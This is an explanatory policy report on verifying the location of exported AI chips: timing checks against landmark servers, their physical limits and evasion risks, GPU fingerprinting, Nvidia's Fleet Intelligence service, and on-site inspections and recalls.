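The auditor first lists the serial numbers of the missing chips. If 26 complete eight-chip servers were missing, they would account for 208 of the 215 and would suggest a late delivery or an unreported move to another building. If the missing chips were single modules from many different servers, the auditor would look at repairs and resale. The list may also show that more than 215 chips are missing. If 250 recorded chips are missing and 35 unrecorded ones have taken their place, the totals still differ by only 215.

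The owner might say that the missing chips broke. The measured replacement rate of about 0.45% a year gives a rough test of that claim. A fleet of 8,000 would need about 36 replacements a year and a fleet of 10,000 about 45. The owner has already reported 85 chips as scrapped or out for repair, nearly twice the 45 expected for the larger fleet. Adding the 215 missing chips would bring the total to 300, almost seven times that number.

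The rate is only a rough guide. It implies about five replacements a year among the 1,056 GPUs in the study, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. New chips may also fail more often in their first months, and the site has just installed 2,000. But even a rate three times higher would predict about 135 replacements, fewer than half of the 300. Failure is also an incomplete explanation, because the owner should still be able to produce a broken module or a receipt from whoever took it away.

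*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), an early version of the study behind the 0.45% figure, analysed two and a half years of GPU errors on a supercomputer called Delta. It projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more capacity than their workload requires in order to absorb failures. That projection concerns GPUs that are unavailable for work, most of which need a restart or a repair and never leave the building, so an owner can't use it to explain the 215 missing chips, even though they are only 2.2% of the expected stock.

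The likely explanation for the shortfall therefore depends on how the auditor counted. If 9,700 chips answered a remote challenge, the other 215 may have been out of service that day, and a second challenge a week later could find most of them. If people counted 9,700 chips in the racks, spares cupboard and storeroom, downtime cannot explain the shortfall, and the owner has to produce the other 215 or the papers that show where they went.

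## Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

A verifier can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply to a remote challenge. This method is called delay-based, or ping-based, location verification. Trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers, send the challenges and measure the round-trip time between sending each challenge and receiving the reply.

### Why satellites and internet addresses are not enough

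Location checks for AI chips time messages over the internet because satellite positioning, which can locate a phone to within a few metres, is hard to use in a data centre. The chips have no satellite receiver, and GPS signals would not reliably reach one inside a building full of metal racks. An owner could connect the chips to a rooftop antenna, but the verifier would then depend on equipment the owner controls.

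Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so anyone with a transmitter can imitate them. Brass and Aarne's 2024 report for IAPS cites a spoofing device that cost about $200 to build, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without the yacht's instruments detecting it. Only armed forces can use encrypted GPS signals. Galileo, the European satellite system, offers authenticated signals, and a later IAPS paper on implementation suggests using them at sites near a restricted border, where the owner would have to install antennas. Authentication may not stop someone from recording genuine signals in one place and replaying them in another.

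Internet addresses are easier to collect, and commercial databases match each one to a likely place, but an address identifies a network connection rather than a building. With a virtual private network, traffic from Shenzhen can appear to come from Johor. Methods that look for nearby Wi-Fi routers or phone masts can also be fooled, and Brass and Aarne cite a researcher who fooled one for less than $120. These methods would need a radio on or beside the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys points out that somebody would also have to map the fixed wireless devices.

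An owner can falsify all of these signals. Timing depends on the speed of light, which the owner cannot change.

### The distance bound

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in the glass of a fibre-optic cable. Suppose a chip is *d* kilometres from a landmark. The challenge has to travel at least *d* kilometres, which takes at least *d*/200 milliseconds, and the reply needs at least as long again. The round-trip time *t*, in milliseconds, therefore cannot be less than *d*/100. Rearranging gives the bound:

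*d* ≤ 100*t*

If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the landmark sends the challenge, the chip is within 100*t* kilometres of the landmark. This holds even if the challenge and the reply take different routes, because neither route can be shorter than the direct distance.

If a chip that BIS has licensed for Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, replies to a landmark in Singapore over fibre in 1.8 ms, it is within 180 km of the landmark. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least about 26 ms over fibre. Even if a smuggler found a faster channel, such as a laser link between satellites, the reply would take more than 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum.

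A cautious verifier could always assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which changes the bound to 150*t*. Brass and Aarne warn that this would make the radius allowed by each reply 50% larger, leaving many chips with truthfully reported locations unverified, perhaps more than half.

Signal delay can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. A reply cannot arrive before the signal has had time to make the round trip, but it can arrive late for reasons such as congestion, a detour, a busy processor or deliberate delay by the owner. If the chip in Johor took 26 ms to answer, the delay would show only that it was within 2,600 km of the landmark, an area that includes Johor.

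A slow reply gives an investigator reason to look further, but it is not evidence that the chip is in Shenzhen. Timing could prove diversion to China only if the chip answered a landmark server in or beside China so quickly that the entire circle of its possible locations lay inside China, and a smuggler has no reason to allow such a reply.

### The protocol

The steps below follow the IAPS implementation paper, with the timed exchange broken down further.

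1. The operators calibrate the landmarks by having them ping one another. They know the distances between landmarks, so they can measure how delay relates to distance on the local network, and they repeat this as the network changes.
2. The server that houses the chip connects to a landmark. The landmark checks the chip's identity by attestation, then passes its network address to other landmarks near the declared site. The owner has to let this traffic through the firewall, which would normally block it.
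3. Each landmark sends a fresh random value and starts its clock.
4. The chip signs the value with its private key. The server's general-purpose processor sends the reply, because most AI chips cannot run an internet connection themselves, but it must not be able to produce the signature.
5. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature afterwards.
6. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
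7. The landmarks convert their shortest times into distances, sign the results and share them. The chip must be in the region that all the distances allow.
8. The system repeats the check over hours or days and flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

The landmark does all the timing, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. The landmark uses the shortest time because a reply can be delayed but cannot arrive sooner than the physical limit allows. If 20 replies from Johor ranged from 1.8 to 9 ms and averaged 3.5 ms, the average would put the chip within 350 km and the minimum within 180 km. Both limits would be correct, but the second is tighter, and the slower replies do not weaken it.

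### What several landmarks add

A delay measurement from one landmark places the chip only somewhere inside a circle. The 180 km circle around Singapore covers the city, most of Johor, the Indonesian island of Batam and part of the Sumatran coast. If the licence covers only Malaysia, moving the chip to Batam would be a re-export that the Singapore reading would not detect.

A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur might help in principle, because Johor Bahru, the state capital, is about 290 km away and Batam is about 345 km away. A reply to Kuala Lumpur in less than 3.4 ms would rule out Batam, but a chip in Johor Bahru could not reply in less than 2.9 ms. The connection would therefore have to be almost perfectly direct, which internet connections seldom are. Brass and Aarne use a measured one-way time of 4.665 ms between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka, which gives a bound of 933 km, more than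 twice the true distance of about 400 km. With the same inefficiency, a reply from Johor Bahru to Kuala Lumpur would give a bound of almost 700 km.

A landmark in Johor Bahru would work better, since a reply in less than about half a millisecond would rule out Batam. No landmark could distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Singapore, which is about a kilometre away across a causeway. An authority that needs to know which side of that border a chip is on would need an inspection or other evidence.

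### Processing time and indirect routes

Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the radius, whatever causes the delay. Designers can control the part of the delay that comes from signing. If a chip took 20 ms to produce a signature, its radius would be 2,000 km even if it were in the same building as the landmark. The attestation report described earlier contains 64 records, far more than a location check needs. Signing only the random value should be quicker, which is one reason to write new firmware for location checks.

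The verifier could also subtract the signing time, but only the shortest time any chip of that model needs to sign. If it subtracted 5 ms and a smuggler's chip needed only 2 ms, the landmark would place the chip up to 300 km closer than it was. Another remedy, a cryptographic technique called distance bounding, takes the signature out of the timed exchange. The chip picks a secret value beforehand and commits to it. When the challenge arrives, the chip combines it with the secret value in one trivial operation and replies at once, then signs a record of the exchange after the timing ends.

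A timed reply bounds the location only of the processor that sends it. If the server's general-purpose processor replies by itself, the AI chip may be somewhere else. A server can therefore pass the timing test for a chip it does not contain, unless the reply requires the chip's own secret. IAPS notes that newer products with the two kinds of processor close together reduce this problem.

Routes are harder to control because network operators choose them for commercial and technical reasons. Brass and Aarne describe a packet that might travel from Moscow to a server in New York by way of St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km when the direct distance is about 7,500 km. They also give an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.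 A 356 ms reply gives a radius of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this reading does not rule out any location.

How much this matters depends on the distance to the nearest restricted territory. A landmark can rule out that territory only if the radius around it does not reach the territory, so each landmark has a longest useful round-trip time. The distances below are approximate.

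| Landmark | Nearest place to rule out | Distance | Round trip must be under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 1,970 km | 19.7 ms |
| Osaka | China's north-eastern corner | 960 km | 9.6 ms |
| Hanoi | China's land border | 135 km | 1.35 ms |
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms |

The Singapore landmark would still work if a chip took ten milliseconds to sign, but the Hanoi landmark would not. The Tokyo chip in Brass and Aarne's example only just passes, since its radius from Osaka is 933 km and the nearest part of China is about 960 km away. Brass and Aarne acknowledge that the circle includes part of North Korea, but consider it very unlikely that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 ms because the country is so poorly connected. A landmark in Tokyo would remove this uncertainty.

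In the second example, a Japanese company has secretly resold a chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The signal takes 24.24 ms to travel one way between the chip and Osaka, which puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka. That area covers Japan and much of China, so the measurement neither proves that the chip has left Japan nor confirms the owner's claim that it is in Tokyo. The owner would need to explain the delay, however, if the Tokyo data centre normally answers in under 5 ms.

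### Estimates that go beyond the physical limit

Calibration can produce smaller circles than a calculation based only on the speed of light. If signals regularly take 9 ms for a round trip between landmarks 400 km apart, a verifier may reasonably assume that a 9 ms reply comes from about 400 km away rather than 900 km. The method that IAPS favours, published by Sheng and colleagues in 2024, draws a curve above about 95% of the observed distances in the calibration data. The curve gives the estimated maximum distance for each delay.

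The estimated maximum is more precise than the physical one, but about one calibration reading in 20 lies beyond it, whereas none can lie beyond the physical maximum. If the errors at five landmarks were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one circle excluded the chip's true position. The real errors are probably related, because landmarks near one another share cables. Sheng and colleagues' method tolerates a minority of faulty landmarks, which helps with both accidental errors and compromised servers.

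A smuggler with an unusually direct connection could also fool a statistical estimate. It is sensible to use the physical bound to support any claim that a chip cannot be in China, and the calibrated estimate to decide which chips to check again. IAPS suggests further checks before anyone opens an investigation, such as tracing the packets' route, comparing it with databases of internet addresses and asking the network provider about its layout.

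Published accuracy figures are encouraging but come from ordinary networked computers, not AI chips. Kohls and Diaz (2022) reported a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Brass and Aarne cite a 2023 method with a median error under 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. With a median error of 100 km, half the estimates are off by more than that. This accuracy would easily distinguish Malaysia from China, but would be of little use in Hanoi, which is much closer to the Chinese border.

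### From internet geolocation to AI chips

Researchers were timing internet connections to locate computers long before anyone proposed doing it with AI chips. The earliest work IAPS cites is a 2001 paper on locating internet hosts. In 2004, Gueye and colleagues published constraint-based geolocation, a method in which landmarks are calibrated against one another and each measured delay limits where the target can be.

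Most of the later schemes that Brass and Aarne reviewed concern data in the cloud. A customer's contract, or the law, may require its data to stay in a particular country, while the provider could save money by moving it. The customer checks where the data is by timing the provider's replies. A provider trying to cut costs is unlikely to lease a private cable to gain a few milliseconds, and few of these papers consider an opponent who would.

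Client Presence Verification (CPV), which Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot published in 2015, is closer to what export enforcement needs. It tests a claim that a device is inside a particular region, rather than finding the device from scratch. It also estimates the delay in each direction separately, because half the round-trip time is a poor estimate of either delay when one direction is slower. Abdou was among the seven academics IAPS interviewed for its implementation paper, though its views are not necessarily theirs.

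Brass and Aarne's report applied this work to chip smuggling. It separates finding a chip that could be anywhere from the easier problem of confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country, which needs only one quick reply from the chip to one well-placed landmark. The check also needs no new hardware, because chips such as the H100 already have a security module that could hold the key and sign the replies after a firmware update. This is the main practical advantage over GPS, and it is why Brass and Aarne thought chipmakers could start soon with the products most at risk of diversion.

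The method depends on the key staying secret, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it. The method also works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion from a warehouse or an airport until the chip fails to come online.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a later prototype on an H100 as rudimentary but successful, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, also mentions a demonstration on H100s. The prototype is good evidence that an existing chip can take part in such an exchange. But Avellar and Grunewald do not report its accuracy, its signing time or the distance between the chip and the server, so we can infer little from it about how small the circle would be at a commercial data centre behind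 a firewall.

### Landmark networks and their cost

Landmarks need little computing power, so an operator can use standard servers or rent them from cloud companies. Their position matters more. IAPS recommends placing them in data centres that connect directly to the networks chip owners use, because a cloud company's private backbone can add delay. In countries with less developed infrastructure, traffic between two domestic sites may pass through another country, so a landmark in the right country can still give a poor reading.

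Brass and Aarne expect a few landmarks to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, since these regions are far from restricted countries. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, each landmark might cover only one metropolitan area. They put the worldwide total at several dozen at most.

They estimate the whole scheme would cost under $1 million, including several years of maintenance. They very tentatively suggest that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, setting up 36 landmarks and running them for three years would cost $270,000 to $810,000.

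Avellar and Grunewald give much higher estimates, at under $1 million for the firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. They cite Brass and Aarne for these numbers, but that 2024 report contains no landmark estimate of that size. A denser network would be one way to reach such a cost. At $6,500 a server, $2.5 million would pay for about 385 landmarks and $12.5 million for about 1,900. The American accuracy study used 450, so a budget in the lower part of that range would be reasonable if regulators wanted city-level precision across a large country. Checking only that chips are outside China should cost much less.

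Both sums are small compared with the value of the hardware. For a million chips, $12.5 million is $12.50 per chip per year, while Chinese universities paid about $30,000 for one chip. But the estimates cover only firmware and servers, not the people who would follow up slow replies. A sparse network saves money on landmarks but clears fewer of the chips that are where they should be, and somebody has to investigate the rest. If a landmark in Hanoi prevented even a few unnecessary visits to Vietnam, it would probably save more than it cost.

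Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers write the firmware and set up the landmarks, and that BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check. This would rely on the companies' engineers rather than the agency's limited staff. But the firm that sold the chips would then be checking whether its own customers had moved them, so BIS would need access to the raw timings and control of some landmarks.

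### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Customers could choose to install the software, which would use the chips' confidential computing features. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which summarises the Reuters report, adds that the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services do.

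Nvidia announced the product as a way to monitor the health and inventory of a fleet of GPUs. It said that its GPUs contain no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", and that the software could read data but not change how a chip operates. This does not rule out delay-based verification, which needs no tracking hardware. But the announcement, the later release post for Fleet Intelligence and the user guide do not mention timing, landmarks or a location estimate.

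The data collection Nvidia has documented is simpler. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, an agent program on each server sends the company the server's public and private internet addresses and each GPU's serial number, among many other details. Nvidia says it collects the public address to trace and audit external access and to identify connections to the internet. That address would also allow an ordinary database lookup of the server's location, with the weaknesses already described.

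The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. The customer assigns these zones, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* took them to mean that the software can detect where the hardware is. A new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone. The agent's command reference, Nvidia's *Usage*, shows that the customer can also type in the zone when enrolling a machine, and later overwrite or delete it. An owner with a server in Shenzhen could therefore enter "Johor" as its zone, and the dashboard would show it in Johor.

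Fleet Intelligence contains most of what a timed check would require. The agent already sends Nvidia signed evidence from the GPU for the daily integrity check, and its settings include an address from which it can fetch a random value. Nvidia could record when it issued the value and when the signed evidence came back, but that interval would include the time the chip needs to gather and sign its measurements. If this took even 200 ms, the bound would be 20,000 km, which covers the whole planet. Nvidia could get a shorter time by pinging the server without involving the GPU, but this would locate the server's internet connection rather than the chip.

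The accuracy The Decoder mentions would fit this second approach, in which timing locates the connection and attestation separately confirms the chip. Nvidia has not said whether its software works that way. The service cannot attest an H100, so for that chip Nvidia would have a serial number but no signed proof of it. The customer can also unenrol a machine with a single command, after which its agent stops sending data to Nvidia.

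## How well location verification resists deception

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the requirement is meant to let BIS audit the identity and location of their hardware. Sooner or later, a compulsory check will reach an owner who wants to give a false answer, and its value will then depend on what the verifier has to assume.

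IAPS sorts chip owners into three classes. Minimally adversarial owners, such as large American technology companies, would spend little on deception and badly want to avoid being caught. Covertly adversarial owners, such as shell companies, would spend a good deal but also want to avoid being caught. Openly adversarial owners, typically hostile states, have large resources and do not mind being caught. IAPS thinks basic security is enough for the minimal class, but calls for exceptionally secure technology against covert adversaries and provably secure technology against open ones.

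### The reply comes from the registered chip

The verifier can safely assume that a timed reply came from the registered chip only if the timed exchange requires that chip's own secret. Chip 1001, which the registry recorded as checked in Hanoi while it was in Shenzhen, would fail such a test. Shenzhen is about 860 km from Hanoi, so the round trip over fibre would take at least 8.6 ms, and a landmark in Hanoi rejects any reply that takes longer than 1.35 ms.

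It is not clear that Nvidia's service, Fleet Intelligence, works this way. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of a report in The Register, lists network delay, power use and temperature among the readings the service collects, and explains that the chip's factory certificate authenticates the whole package. But the chip's signature on a delay figure does not show that the chip took part in the exchange that produced the figure.

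### The key has not left the chip

Nvidia did not design its on-chip keys to withstand laboratory attacks by a chip's owner. Its white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), places "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the scope of confidential computing. If an owner extracted a key from a chip, a valid signature would no longer prove that the chip was present.

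Better physical protection would secure this assumption. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI hardware with a secure processor that could enforce rules on the chip's use. Its location check needs only one part of that design, a reliable identity. According to the paper, stronger protection of the identity key should make the result much more trustworthy than today's chips allow. But new hardware would not protect the chips that customers already have.

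In the meantime, the loss of one key undermines only one registry entry, because each chip has its own key. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who recovered the identity secrets from decommissioned hardware could in theory give another processor its identity. The registry should raise an alarm if it receives any reply under a scrapped chip's identity.

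### The landmarks are honest

The verifier relies on each landmark's clock and stated position. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which false reports from a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km.

Mistakes as well as sabotage can distort location checks. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a preprint that tests location checks on rented GPUs, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed one machine from 169 public measurement probes. One probe recorded a round trip of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far its registered position was from the machine. Its operator had presumably registered the wrong place. Comparing it with the other 168 probes, which agreed with one another, was enough to justify discarding it.

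Majority voting of this kind protects location estimates that use many landmarks. The simpler check, that a chip is not in China, needs only one quick reply to one well-placed landmark, so one dishonest landmark could clear any number of chips. Requiring quick replies to two landmarks run by different operators would remove that weakness. This would be easy to arrange in Singapore but harder near a border. IAPS wants many landmarks close to the sites of most concern, because they make it harder to keep up a false location, but it also warns that servers within an adversary's reach are easier to take over.

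In some designs the chip does the timing, which could allow it to report only that it is in a permitted area. The chip must then verify that the landmarks are genuine. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus points out in the Semiconductor Engineering article that the owner of a private data centre controls the network the chip would be measuring. He would therefore have the chip authenticate the servers during startup.

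### Delay reflects distance

Before anyone applied delay-based methods to AI chips, Abdou (2015), in *Internet Location Verification*, found that they generally had no way to protect the delays they measured from tampering. A client with full control of those delays could accurately choose the location the verifier would see in all three of the representative techniques tested.

Those techniques estimated where a device was and treated a long delay as evidence of a long distance. The check IAPS recommends accepts only replies that arrive within a strict time limit and does not infer distance from a long delay, so an owner who slows the replies can only keep the chip from passing.

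Delay-based geolocation still depends on an assumption about the fastest possible connection. Gondree and Peterson, whose 2013 work IAPS quotes, state that the method works only if no private network much better than the internet connects the sites.

A verifier can avoid assumptions about the owner's connection by basing its limits on the speed of light in a vacuum. The Singapore limit for ruling out Hainan then falls from 19.7 to 13.1 ms, which a well-connected chip in Johor would still meet easily. The Hanoi limit falls from 1.35 to 0.9 ms. A network connection can be that fast, since Alpay and Alpay measured a round trip of 0.79 ms between one of their machines and the nearest probe. But that would leave about 0.1 ms for the chip to sign its reply, which is probably too little without distance bounding.

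### Silence has a meaning

A chip that is switched off, in a crate or cut off from outside networks sends no reply, so the verifier learns nothing about where it is and cannot tell, for example, whether it is in Johor or Shenzhen.

A chip's past replies give some clues. IAPS suggests separating chips that have never reported from those that reported for a time and then stopped, and watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply delay. Such a change may mean the chip has moved, but a new network provider can also cause it.

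If owners must declare in advance which chips will be offline and where they are, the verifier can check whether an owner has met that obligation instead of guessing why a chip is silent. Suppose an exporter has sold 10,000 chips, of which 50 have been diverted and never answer, and 400 others are off or offline on the day of the check. Without declarations, only 11% of the 450 silent chips are diverted. With them, honest owners might declare 380 of the 400, and 71% of the remaining 70 silent chips would be diverted.

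A dishonest owner could also file a false declaration. But the declaration would name a building and list serial numbers, which an inspector could check, and the authorities could punish the owner for the false statement without finding the chips.

According to CSIS's description of the Chip Security Act when it was introduced, exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. One missed reply to a location check would hardly count as such evidence, but a customer's refusal to explain a month of missed replies might. The exporter will notice either only if its customers have agreed to answer the checks. Nvidia's new condition is a step towards such agreements, since a neocloud that unenrols a machine will now be breaking a requirement, whereas enrolment used to be optional.

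Chips that cannot reply to location checks need separate rules. For chips in transit, a licence could set a date by which each must first reply, and the exporter would have to account for the shipment if any chip missed it. Chips in data centres that have no outside connection for security reasons can never reply. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says these sites could use periodic on-site audits instead.

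### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip without a key. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips of the same model, and software can measure some of them. Before sale, each chip would run a fingerprinting program, and a registry would store the result. After sale, a landmark would request a new run, time the reply and compare the result with the stored one.

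A chip's owner could easily record and replay a fingerprint that never changed. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that alters what it measures. The registry stores results for many seeds, and each check uses a seed the owner has not seen before. The owner must not be able to guess the seeds or run the program on every possible seed in advance.

In each round of the program, one thread from each of the GPU's many processing blocks waits for a time set by the seed, then adds one to a shared counter and records the number it found there. The order in which the blocks reach the counter varies from chip to chip. The fingerprint is the recorded numbers from all the rounds, joined together.

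Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program 10 times on each with each of 2 seeds, for 480 runs in all. For every chip and seed, they treated 8 runs as the registered record and held back 2 for verification, repeating this over the possible ways of dividing the runs. The registered run closest to each held-back run came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from a pair of verification runs raised accuracy to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a further test on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

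These are good results for a first attempt, but the test differs slightly from the check a registry would need. The closest match among 24 chips is always one of the 24, even if the chip that replied is not among them. A registry needs to decide whether a reply matches the record for one particular chip. That requires a cut-off, and measurements of how often it would accept the wrong chip or reject the right one. The registry's task is easier in one respect, because it knows which chip to expect and does not have to pick it out of a million. Even so, an accuracy of 98.5%, the lower end of the interval for paired runs, would mean 150 errors in every round of checks on 10,000 chips.

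Registering each chip before sale would also take about 100 minutes, because weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds and each seed would need 8 runs.

The harder problem is timing. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark measures the run and the signal's journey together, so it has to subtract the expected running time to get the distance. A 1% error in the expected time is 29 ms, which at 100 km per millisecond can add 2,900 km to the possible distance, more than the roughly 2,600 km between Shenzhen and Singapore. A landmark in Hanoi, with its 1.35 ms limit, would need the expected running time to be accurate to one part in 2,000, even with no allowance for network delay.

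The program's running time would therefore have to be very consistent and impossible to shorten. Tee and Happel recognise both requirements, but they do not report how much the running time varied and leave open whether an owner could make the program finish sooner. A much shorter program would help. A verifier could also time a quick signed reply to establish distance and use the slow fingerprint only to confirm identity, but the distance measurement would then depend on the key again. Combining the methods would still be stronger than using either alone, because a deceiver would have to defeat both.

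Tee and Happel also want evidence that fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and temperature changes. They have not ruled out that someone could simulate a chip fast enough to answer in its place. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who could evade the known ones could not be sure what the next check would use.

### What the published tests cover

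Alpay and Alpay tested a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach memory, and found that the map of these times for one RTX 5090 hardly changed over six hours at full load. Their classifier also told an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show how well the method separates chips of the same model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a third kind of fingerprint, based on small differences in rounding, that is meant to identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip. It could expose an older GPU passed off as an H200, but not one H200 substituted for another.

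The location results from the same preprint are more impressive, though they varied mainly with landmark density. The 168 usable probes placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and excluded all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. A V100 with fewer landmarks nearby was placed within 270 km. With only 30 landmarks, the tightest circle around a machine in Sofia had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test accepted Reykjavik as a possible location.

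In Alpay and Alpay's B200 test, the probes timed a network connection to the server, and the fingerprint came from a separate program on the GPU. Recording both in one certificate stops anyone from altering them later, but it does not show that the GPU took part in the timed exchange, which is the first thing the verifier needs to know. The preprint therefore does not fully support their argument that the fingerprint ties the network timing to a particular chip, so that no other machine could respond in its place.

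A small team of generalist software engineers built the H100 prototype of a timed check in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. That suggests the basic mechanism is easy to build, but not that it is hard to deceive. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Its experiments test whether data stays protected between processor and GPU. None of these studies tests whether a determined owner who has the hardware could deceive a complete location check, and none of them tests Fleet Intelligence.

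### Impossible to evade, or too expensive

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, reports that Nvidia has objected to location verification because it is not foolproof. This is true, and most supporters accept it. Dorsey concedes that perfect security may be impossible and argues that the check need only make circumvention harder, more expensive and more likely to be detected. Avellar and Grunewald apply the same standard to every method they review.

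On that standard, a check succeeds if evading it costs more than the diverted chips are worth to whoever pays for the evasion. A dealer compares the cost with its profit, which is less than the price of the chip, while a buyer with no lawful source may pay well above the ordinary price. The roughly $30,000 a chip that Chinese universities paid is a reasonable starting point for estimating the chips' worth.

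How well verification resists deception then depends on the number of chips. If deceiving the system cost a one-off $1 million, a smuggler moving nine chips, the average shipment that C4ADS found, would face a cost of about $111,000 a chip and give up. For 10,000 chips, the cost would be $100 each. A verifier should therefore favour safeguards that cost the deceiver more with every chip, such as separate keys and separate fingerprints. Abdou proposed something similar for intermediaries that relay other people's traffic. Each client would have to solve a computing puzzle during the check, which would expose an intermediary with more than a certain number of clients.

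Repeated checks also make deception harder. If a deception had a 99% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, it would have a 59% chance of surviving a year of weekly checks and less than a 3% chance of surviving daily ones. In practice, failures would cluster, because a deception that works today will usually work tomorrow, and honest chips also produce odd readings. But the deceiver has to keep the deception running and repair it whenever the network changes, and IAPS expects this work to strain even a state that does not mind being caught.

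A treaty partner cannot rely on cost in the same way. A government that wants to train a forbidden model will not compare the cost of defeating verification with the market price of the chips, and it can spread the cost of a large research effort over its whole stock of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies a stricter standard. It finds that verification built into the chips faces "severe security challenges", including suppliers that the verifier does not trust, and that insecure chips may need replacing. Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years, but consider the H100's protection against a return to older firmware probably not secure enough, so new chips could be needed.

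For export enforcement, the cheaper standard is adequate if someone follows up when a chip fails the check. Avellar and Grunewald propose continuous timing checks as a first line of detection, followed by a video or in-person audit when a reading looks wrong.

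## Physical inspection, video checks and random recalls

When a timing check gives a suspicious reading, or a chip is in a crate and cannot respond to one, someone has to inspect the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe four ways to do this: an inspector can visit the site, watch it through fixed cameras, direct its staff over a video call, or require the owner to send chips in.

### Visits

Before a visit, the company sends the inspector its export licence, end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, a map of the racks and a list of serial numbers. It also sends the names and credentials of the staff who will be present. On site, the inspector checks the number of chips against the records, reads the serial numbers of a random sample and photographs the equipment. A written report then lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

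An inspector's visit can expose a large fraud even without a good list of chips. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and shows the inspector a building that could not hold half of them, that is enough to open an investigation without checking serial numbers.

### Cameras and video walkthroughs

Fixed cameras record the racks between visits. Each camera stores a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so the inspector can confirm that the footage came from that device. Each is also in view of another camera, which would record anyone tampering with it. The main danger is that someone replaces the real video feed with a synthetic one. To prevent this, Avellar and Grunewald would have the auditor control an encrypted stream and ask staff to perform unscripted actions. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items, because a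 deceiver would then have to fake two kinds of sensor data at once. Suitable cameras may be hard to find. The ones nuclear inspectors use are not for sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they suggest adds the time and place to its footage.

In a video walkthrough, the site's staff carry the camera and the auditor tells them where to go, which rack to open and which serial number to show. Staff may also have to hold up a code the auditor has just given them. The code proves that the video is live but not that the building is the declared one, since a server room in Shenzhen can look much like one in Johor. Avellar and Grunewald therefore have staff film the outside of the building too, and want the video to carry signed location data. That data would be weak evidence if it came from satellite signals that the owner could imitate.

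### Recalls

For a recall, BIS would tell the owners of randomly chosen chips to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and return it, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

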